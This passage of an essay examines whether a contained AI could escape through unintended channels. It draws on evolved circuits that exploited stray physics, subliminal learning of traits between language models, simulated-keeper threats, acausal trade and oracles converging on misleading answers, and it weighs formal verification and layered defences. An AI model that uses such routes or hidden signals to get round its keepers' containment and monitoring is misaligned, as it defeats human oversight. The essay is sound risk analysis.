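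Thompson then worked out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path of wires and cells that could lead to the output, which left only about half of the circuit. Next, a program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value and tested the circuit again. If the circuit did as well as before, the program left that cell fixed and tried another. The automatic test did not detect the effects of some cells because they were so small, so Thompson checked those cells himself, watching the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

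Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no wired path to the output. Holding one of these at a constant value made the circuit work very badly, although no other cell used its result. Thompson inferred that such cells affected their immediate neighbours without using the normal wires, probably through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields. He and a colleague later found that the unconnected cells all lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical. They never fully explained how the circuit measured time. It seemed to be inactive during the pulses whose length it was measuring. It failed when they simulated it and when they rebuilt it from separate chips.

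The circuit was closely fitted to the conditions of the search. It worked over the ten-degree temperature range that the laboratory had gone through in those weeks, but it made mistakes when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

### The evolved radio

A second search at Sussex had a stranger result. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal by itself. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell limited the search to ten transistors, plugged into a board of electronic switches that could connect them in any combination.

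Randomly connected transistors rarely oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to select. Layzell therefore also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced circuits that oscillated within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency unstable.

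These circuits were apparently amplifying radio waves from the PCs in the laboratory. The radio signal was steady enough during the test, which lasted only two thousandths of a second, to earn a good score. A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, so the researchers looked for both. The copper tracks on the circuit board could act as the aerial, and they led to an open switch, which lets almost no current through. When somebody held a hand near the board, the output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or was earthed, which confirmed how sensitive the input was.

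Other circuits relied on equipment that nobody considered part of the experiment. Some stopped working when the researchers unplugged the oscilloscope, because current had been flowing to earth through it. To check this, the researchers simulated the circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and it worked. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and filters to smooth the mains.

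### What the searches had that a contained AI would lack

The experiments are good evidence that real hardware has more channels than its designers have in mind, since the searches found some with no knowledge of physics and no aim beyond a higher score. A system that understood physics would presumably find more. Neither experiment was an escape, though, because the circuits sent nothing to anybody and the radio only received information from outside.

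But both searches could arrange the hardware in ways that ordinary design rules forbid, which an AI in a box might not be able to do. Bird and Layzell consider this freedom essential, because a component can take on an unexpected function only if nobody has fixed its function in advance. A program on an ordinary processor can choose which instructions to run, but it can't reconnect the transistors.

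The searches also received constant feedback. Thompson's program tested about 250,000 of roughly 10^542 possible designs, and it succeeded because each test showed whether the designs were getting closer to the goal. His earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed. An AI trying to affect something outside its box might get no feedback, since it couldn't see whether anything had happened.

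It could try to calculate the effects instead, but a simulation contains only the interactions that its programmer thought to include, so Bird and Layzell think it's practically impossible to discover a new kind of sensor in one. Their own simulation of an oscillator didn't oscillate, even though it included all the stray electrical effects they expected. Small differences between parts also mattered, since swapping the transistors for others of the same model changed an oscillator's frequency by as much as 30%. A superintelligence could build better simulations, but it would still need measurements of its particular machine and of whatever was in the room. It would need these less for sending a crude signal, which doesn't have to be finely tuned, than for doing anything delicate with one.

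### Traits hidden in numbers

People guarding an AI might check every word of its output and still pass on something they couldn't see. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on these lists, which never mentioned owls.

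Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students of a teacher with no favourite named the same one 12% of the time. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Students of a teacher that gave malicious answers also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

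Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* gives Cloud's explanation, which is that training a student to resemble its teacher in one way tends to make it similar in others. A short calculation shows why for a teacher that acquired its trait through training. A model's behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. Suppose that teacher and student began with the same weights and that the teacher's have since changed by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

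Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever their outputs differ. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If the two models began with different weights, J differs between them and the argument fails.

Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspected that the researchers had failed to remove every meaningful reference to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could do no better than chance at identifying which ones were associated with the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested the related idea that the numbers carry faint but meaningful hints. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. Adding random noise to the weights of both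 models should drown out such hints, but it made the effect 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This suggests that the signal consists largely of accidental quirks that the two models share and that would be meaningless to a human reader.

In the original study, the effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that the signal is partly specific to the model that produced it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition most thoroughly, mostly with small models, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. When teacher and student came from the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, and in those runs the probability of the animal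 typically rose by 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of less than one point. A shared origin isn't necessary, but it made the effect far stronger.

In one exception, Tang and colleagues trained the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. But this method let the student learn directly from the probability of the animal's name, and the effect fell sharply when the researchers left those names out of the training.

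The effect is also unreliable. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student that named wolves in about 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but only 13% when given none. The untrained model named them 9% of the time. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. That conclusion was too strong, because Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect by training all the weights, but the effect does depend on the instructions.

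A student model sometimes picks up the subject of its teacher model's preference but not whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from a teacher that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named cats in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did make a large difference when the subject was the colour crimson.

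Subliminal learning matters for containment if developers train a new model on a contained AI's output, particularly if both models come from the same original. A bad tendency could then spread without anyone seeing it in the data. The experiments don't show that an AI can do this on purpose, or that it can pass on plans as well as tendencies.

### What a channel needs

For an AI to escape through an unintended channel, it needs a sender, a medium, a receiver, and someone or something that acts on the message. All four were present in the experiments, though in different places:

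| Case | Sender | Medium | Receiver | What acted on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved chip | Unconnected cells | Probably the power supply or electromagnetic fields | Neighbouring cells | The rest of the circuit |
| Evolved radio | Nearby PCs | Radio waves | The circuit board | The program that scored the circuit |
| Subliminal learning | Teacher model | Lists of numbers | Student model | The training process |

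Of these examples, subliminal learning is the closest to an escape from containment, because the AI sends a signal to a separate system. But the researchers provided that system, moved the data to it and ran the training. The evolved radio had a receiver only because hundreds of rounds of selection had built one around an existing signal. A contained AI would have to affect outside equipment or people that nobody had prepared to receive its signal.

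An AI that sends signals through an unintended channel also needs a receiver that recognizes them as a message. A device that picks up a computer's radio emissions will normally treat them as interference. A very weak signal may be enough if the AI has an accomplice outside who is listening and knows the code. But somebody would have to recruit the accomplice first, presumably through a better channel.

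Leaking a message is also much easier than moving a model. At 1,000 bits a second, a page of text would take about 24 seconds to send. A large model might occupy a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, which would take about 250 years at the same rate. A channel a thousand times faster would still take three months, and somebody at the other end would need to store the data without errors and run the model on a suitable computer.

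An AI might not need to move itself. If a short message could persuade somebody to release it or to build something, the AI's size would hardly matter.

### Three grades of plausibility

People have suggested many unusual ways out of a box, and they are not equally plausible. They fall into three grades:

1. Side effects of a kind that researchers have already observed.
2. Routes that known physics allows but nobody has demonstrated.
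3. Routes that need new physics or a contested position in philosophy.

Signals leaking from isolated computers and traits passing through training data both belong to the first grade. Developers who rely on containment have to plan for them, whatever they think about superintelligence. However, the observed effects are leaks rather than escapes, and people had set up the receiving end.

An escape by an AI without an accomplice would belong to the second grade. The AI would have to work out how to use a side effect of its hardware, reach equipment that nobody had prepared, and cause a change there that helped it. This wouldn't break any law of physics, and the evolved circuits are a reason not to dismiss it, but it would probably be very hard without feedback or a willing receiver. Deliberate use of subliminal learning also belongs in this grade, though it seems less far-fetched because developers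 already train models on the output of other models. The hardware route matters most when the AI has little or no ordinary output.

One third-grade route is new physics. A jailer in 1800 could not have guarded against radio, because nobody knew about it, and today's physicists may be ignorant of something similar. The physicist Sean Carroll gave the main objection in a 2021 paper on the physics of everyday life. According to quantum field theory, if an unknown particle interacted with ordinary matter strongly enough to affect everyday objects, physicists could also make it by colliding ordinary particles, and would have found it by now. Any new particles must therefore be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to matter in a computer. If Carroll is right, we are much less likely than people in 1800 to be missing physics that an AI could use to escape. His argument doesn't cover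 unfamiliar uses of known physics, such as the evolved radio.

### Simulated keepers and distant minds

Other routes in the third grade depend on philosophy. Stuart Armstrong described one in a 2010 LessWrong post, *The AI in a box boxes you*. The AI tells its keeper that it is running several million exact simulations of them, all having the same conversation, and that it will torture every copy that refuses to let it out. If there are N copies and the keeper cannot tell which one they are, their chance of being the original seems to be 1/(N + 1), or about one in a million with a million copies. The reasoning resembles Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument, which holds that if nearly all minds with experiences like ours are simulated, we should think that we probably are too.

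The usual objection is that the threat works only on people who would give in to it. A simulated keeper can't release anybody, so the AI gains only if the real one opens the box. Torturing the copies after a refusal would achieve nothing, and if the AI knows that its keeper ignores such threats, it has no reason to make them. The threat also depends on the keeper believing that a simulated person can suffer, which philosophers dispute, and that the AI has enough computing power to simulate millions of people. The keepers control the hardware and could switch it off. The threat reaches the keeper as ordinary text, so it is an unusual form of persuasion rather than an additional channel.

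Influence could also run the other way, from a simulated world into an isolated AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered an ideal predictor that weighs every program that could have produced its data, favouring shorter ones. Some short programs would describe universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. If those beings realised that a predictor was considering their universe, they could make accurate predictions until it relied on them, then make a false one that served their purposes. If the AI's keepers acted on that prediction, the beings would influence the real world. The main difficulty is that no computer can run this predictor, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. It is unclear whether a practical approximation would consider a hypothesis as elaborate as a universe with manipulative inhabitants.

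The most exotic proposal involves no signal. Suppose two exact copies of a person sit in separate rooms, and each must choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that one gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The copies think alike, so each can expect the other to make the same choice, and both do better by cooperating. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in 1983. It can also work for imperfect copies. If they choose alike with probability p, a cooperator can expect 3p points and a defector p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

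Caspar Oesterheld extended the idea in a 2017 paper, *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many distant agents who reason much as we do. If we take their values into account, that is evidence that they take ours into account too. Writers call this kind of bargain acausal trade because neither side affects the other. An isolated AI might reason the same way about minds it could never contact.

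Causal decision theorists reject the first step because they think a choice should depend only on what it causes, and one copy's choice has no effect on the other's. Defecting earns more whatever the other copy does, 5 instead of 3 if it cooperates and 1 instead of nothing if it defects. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades without agreeing. Those who accept the first step still have to work out what distant agents want and how closely their choices match ours.

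Even if Oesterheld is right, acausal trade wouldn't let an AI out of its box. The benefits occur wherever the distant agents are, so they matter only to an AI that cares about what happens there. For the trade to change anything nearby, someone within reach of the box would have to predict what the AI would offer and act on that prediction. Human keepers could hardly predict the offers of an AI far more capable than they are, and they could refuse to try.

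Correlated choices could also defeat a safeguard Bostrom has suggested, which is to build several slightly different oracles and pass on an answer only if they all agree. If the oracles were similar enough, they might all settle on the same misleading answer without communicating. This requires no distant minds, and the answer would leave the box in the ordinary way, when the keepers read it.

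## How to reason about escape routes nobody has thought of

Yudkowsky worries more about escape routes nobody has thought of than about the known ones in the three grades of plausibility. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, he and Soares write that the picture of an AI stuck in a box rests on "a failure of imagination", because people don't credit the AI with even the resourcefulness they would show in its place. This suggests a more general argument, that people's failure to think of a way out is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

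How weak it is depends on how good the search was. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a route exists, and let s be the chance that the search would find it if it did. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a route exists after a search has found nothing is p(1 − s)/(1 − ps):

| Probability before the search | Search would find 10% of routes | 50% of routes | 90% of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
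| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

People would presumably find very few of the routes that only a superintelligence could discover, so a failed search should lower anyone's estimate of the chance of escape only slightly. Someone who started at 1% should end up just under 1%. Anyone who thinks escape is likely needs a separate reason, and most of the reasons offered are comparisons with chess, earlier centuries or computer security.

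### Predicting the result without the moves

A chess novice can't predict a champion's moves but can predict who will win. *Vingean uncertainty*, on Arbital, a website of explanations to which Yudkowsky contributed much of the AI material, explains why this is reasonable. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as it did by making those moves. The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a human with amplified intelligence.

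Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason you missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

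We can therefore be confident about an outcome without listing the moves that lead to it, but only if we have other evidence, such as Deep Blue's record. Chess also has fixed rules and gives both players the same pieces, whereas an isolated AI would start with far less than its keepers. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal tested how much an engine's skill is worth when it starts with fewer pieces. An amateur rated about 1100, titotal played Stockfish, which is rated about 3550. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten without its queen and about half without two bishops. But when Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

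Engines trained to play with a handicap are a better test than Stockfish, which chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply as well as it would. The Leela Chess Zero project has trained such engines. Its *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that one of them played 31 slow games without a rook against people with an average rating of 2166, close to master level. It won 18, drew eight and lost five. In fast games, a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even against the project's engine when it plays without a queen. An advantage that looks decisive may not be enough against an opponent that is good at exploiting human mistakes.

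The weaker player does better with time to think and a simple position. Without a rook, Leela performed about 600 rating points worse in slow games than in fast ones, although it moved quickly in both. titotal beat Stockfish by exchanging pieces at every opportunity, and Leela won in Jerusalem by keeping the board complicated. Containment is an attempt to give the AI the simplest possible position. A player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, however well they play. An AI in a good enough box might likewise be unable to escape, but we can't learn from chess whether a particular box is good enough.

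### Domains too rich to list

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, named the problem that an isolated AI's keepers face. An agent is cognitively uncontainable, relative to us, when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. This depends on the domain. A novice can't foresee everything a chess program might do on the board, but can be confident that it won't knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, people can play perfectly, so even a superintelligence could do no better than draw. An agent can also surprise us without being cleverer than us, as happened with the evolved radio.

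*Rich domain*, a related page, calls a domain rich if it is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and if what we know of its workings doesn't let us easily prove that some outcome is impossible. The second condition matters more for containment. Nobody could list all the possible games of chess, but a lone king still can't give checkmate, because the rules forbid it from moving next to the other king. Similarly, an AI's keepers might be able to prove that none of its strategies would work, even if they can't list them.

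*Real is rich* claims that almost all real-world problems are rich, or might be for all we know. A chess player, for example, could also annoy the opponent, bribe the referees, sabotage the cameras or turn badly designed circuits into a radio. The paper proposes assigning at least a one-in-three probability to any superintelligence being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are about as limited as those of an oracle that only reports whether statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory.

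The page doesn't derive the figure of one in three. Most of its examples require a body, money or an opponent in the same room, and an isolated AI might have none of these. An AI that is uncontainable in this sense also wouldn't necessarily escape. For example, titotal couldn't have listed Stockfish's strategies, but still beat it when it played without a queen.

A longer version of the page, Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, mentions an exception. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but presumably no AI could use this to control anything there. An AI in a box likewise always has some influence outside it, because almost everything affects almost everything else, but much of that influence may be just as useless to it.

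### An air conditioner in the tenth century

Another argument is that an AI might have a plan that people wouldn't recognise as one when they saw it. *Strong uncontainability* gives the analogy of asking somebody from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool their houses. They could make sensible suggestions, such as building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. But they wouldn't expect an air conditioner to work even if they saw exact plans for one, because they wouldn't know how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure or that electricity can drive a compressor.

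Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, emphasises how limited human language is and concludes that human thought is limited too. This gives keepers good reason to doubt that they could spot a hidden function by reading an AI's designs. They might not understand the function even if someone explained it to them.

The thought experiment is less convincing as evidence about physics. *Strong uncontainability* itself notes that chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be sure that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. People in the tenth century had no tested theory of heat, so their ignorance is a poor guide to ours. The page also cites the absence of visible aliens as weak evidence against some surprises, such as faster-than-light travel, which would make that absence harder to explain.

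The twentieth century had copper tubing, refrigerants and power stations as well as the knowledge to build an air conditioner. An engineer from 1950 locked in a tenth-century cell would know how an air conditioner works but couldn't build one. The engineer's best hope would be a jailer who took an interest in the drawings and could get a blacksmith to work from them. An isolated AI is in much the same position, so the answers its keepers choose to use are a greater danger than unknown physics.

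*Strong uncontainability* asks how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that they had contained an AI with no rich output channel, and whether that confidence should be more like 20% or 80%. It leaves the question open and doesn't claim that escape is certain.

### The habits of computer security

Security engineers already defend systems against attacks they can't list. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a computer that stores its users' passwords in a file. A worried programmer might encrypt the file, but the computer needs the key to decrypt it, so the key must also be on the machine, where a thief could steal it. The programmer has blocked one imagined attack but still assumes that the computer can keep a secret it can read. The usual solution removes the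 need for that assumption by storing only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can use to check a password but not to recover it.

The history of ordinary software supports this habit. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, describes a hacking contest that year in which one man broke into all four major web browsers, after decades of work to secure them. He argues that we have to assume any sufficiently large software system has flaws an attacker could exploit. But hackers can install a browser at home and attack it for months, whereas an AI may be unable to inspect the system that confines it, and the people guarding it might notice a failed attempt.

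Hackers also want to break in, whereas an AI may not want to get out. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that the comparison holds even without hostility. Designers want the AI to behave as if their security assumptions were true, but training pushes it towards behaviour that fits the facts. If an assumption is false, a strong enough learner will tend to discover this. That is a reason to expect the AI to notice a gap in the security, though it would still need some reason to use it.

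### Whether anything could refute the argument

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's method as closer to theology than to science. The paper mainly objects to predictions about AI's motives, but the criticism applies at least as well to claims about unknown escape routes. If an AI stays confined for a year, someone who believes such routes exist can reply that it wasn't clever enough yet, or that it was waiting. The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion, because there may also be ways of catching an AI that nobody has thought of.

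Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, shows that all of computer security has this problem. A successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but no observation proves that it is secure, so nobody can refute a claim that some precaution is necessary. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but that doesn't prove that nobody will ever guess it. Precautions therefore accumulate. Memorising a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would be equivalent to memorising 1,362 digits of pi.

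Herley also suggests stating the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. Nobody can refute the claim that some escape route exists, but a month-long test could refute the claim that a particular AI will affect a device outside its box within a month. The keepers' claim that their box is good enough is also testable, since one escape would refute it. Being hard to refute doesn't make a claim false, but people who expect an escape should be able to name an observation that would make them less confident.

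### Physical limits and selective evidence

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accuses them of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. If "superintelligent" means able to achieve anything, a superintelligence can escape by definition, but this doesn't show what a real machine could do. A real machine has limited energy, bandwidth and time. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a channel with bandwidth B and ordinary random noise can reliably carry at most B × log₂(1 + S/N) bits a second, where S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. With a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and a signal a thousandth as powerful as the noise, the limit is about 1.4 bits a second, however ingenious the code.

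The best reply is that Shannon's formula applies to one channel at a time, and the AI might use a channel that nobody has measured. Some limits do cover unlisted channels. For example, a computer can't keep giving out more energy than it takes in, but a message needs so little energy that this limit rules out almost no messages. Physical limits are therefore much better at ruling out brute force than at ruling out a short message.

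Another objection is that the published attacks give a misleading picture. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip over and over until bits change in the neighbouring rows. Sceptics say its success often depends on the particular chip and its error correction, so it may work on one machine and fail on the next. We also rarely hear about failures, because a researcher who spends a year failing to get a signal out of an isolated computer has little to publish.

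Some successful attacks are also unpublished, since intelligence agencies don't announce theirs. And the AI needs only one route to work. The published attacks are therefore good evidence that unexpected channels are common, but they don't show how likely one is to be usable from inside a particular box.

### Small chances of vast harm

A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. If the calculation includes everyone who might live in the future, it can justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the danger. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people by magic unless you hand over five dollars. You can't be certain that the threat is empty, but a rule that makes you pay everyone who makes such a threat must be wrong. Caution also carries tiny chances of disaster,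 because an AI that people were too cautious to build might have prevented some other catastrophe.

Yudkowsky replies that he thinks the chance of disaster is high, so he doesn't need to multiply a tiny probability by a vast harm. This is a fair defence of a case that rests on ordinary routes, such as faulty software or keepers who give in, but not of one that rests on the most exotic routes. If somebody thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that an AI could use new physics to escape, that might justify a small precaution, but it shouldn't decide whether to build the AI.

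### Layers, proofs and not building

Keepers who take unknown escape routes seriously can put several independent layers of protection around the AI, try to prove mathematically that it can't get out, or decide not to build it.

Layers work best when they fail for different reasons. If each of three layers has a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three fail 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance that some unknown route gets past every layer of this kind, the total risk rises to about 1.1%. A fourth such layer only lowers it to about 1%, because that route gets past it too. Encrypting the password file had the same weakness, because it relied on the same assumption as the protection it was meant to strengthen. Layers are also hard to evaluate. Herley notes that passengers have the same experience with or without lifeboats unless the ship sinks.

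A proof covers every case within its assumptions, so it could rule out escape routes nobody has imagined if those assumptions hold. One approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a definition of safety, and a program that checks whether the AI's behaviour is safe in that model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used tool for testing software, objected that somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) likewise notes that behaviour can pass the check and still be catastrophic if the model is wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports research on such models but acknowledges that reliable simplifications of physical laws are still hard to construct.

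Böhme gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of code. In 2013 researchers proved, in 200,000 lines, that seL4 kept information where it belonged. Four years later, an attack called Spectre broke this guarantee by measuring small differences in how long the processor took to do things. The proof was correct for its model of the computer, but the model left out these timing differences.

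Newer proofs state such gaps openly. *Containment Verification* (2026) guarantees limits on an AI agent's actions whatever the agent's aims, provided that all its actions on the outside world pass through one checked boundary. Its formal model leaves out side channels, timing and hardware behaviour, so the paper recommends other protections as well. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour above a certain level of complexity. Like the uncomputability argument, this result still allows proofs about particular cases.

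The fullest debate about physical models is in Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* and its comments. Dickson argues that engineers give estimates, not guarantees, when they forecast how a real system will perform. In the comments, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro cited Sean Carroll's paper as evidence that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, and added that people can design systems to be easy to verify. He also expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and AI has since become very good at proofs.

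Other commenters accepted much of this but doubted that it would be enough. One argued that engineers use different approximations for different problems and fill the gaps with measurements, so somebody who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it freezes under pressure. Another thought it feasible to prove that a program does what its author wants, but far harder to prove that it will never set off an unknown fault in somebody else's database, because that proof would need a description of everything the program might affect. Proving that an isolated AI has no unintended channel is hard for the same reason.

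Not building the AI is the only response that works whatever physics turns out to allow. Yudkowsky and Soares favour this response and want an international ban. Their proposal assumes that governments can agree on a ban and detect anyone who breaks it, and that the world can do without the AI's benefits. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, rejects the premise that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and would manage its risks much as we manage those of other sciences.

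Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through many intermediate stages, at which they could resist control in some situations but not others. People could then find and correct problems as they did with cars and aeroplanes. This should work for a route that an early AI finds and uses clumsily, but not for one that only a much stronger AI could find, unless people could recover from its first use.

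### Whether to publish scenarios

People who warn about unknown routes face an awkward choice about whether to give an example. If they don't, sceptics conclude that they have none. If they do, sceptics attack its details, and are then told that the AI would find another route. Critics of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example, for instance, spent much of their effort on whether diamond-like machines could exist. Barnett and colleagues also object to the storytelling in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, where one of the three parts is about a fictional AI called Sable.

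Given a specific scenario, engineers can block the route it describes and other researchers can test its premises. But the scenario may also give ideas to would-be attackers, and keepers who have blocked every listed route may become too confident that there are no others.

The reason a scenario fails determines how much we can infer from it about unlisted routes. If ten different routes all fail because nothing outside the box would respond to the AI's signal, that is also evidence against unlisted routes. If each fails because of its own minor flaw, an AI might find a version without the flaw. Publishing what each step of a route would require is therefore more useful than publishing detailed instructions, and it gives less help to anyone who wants to try the route.
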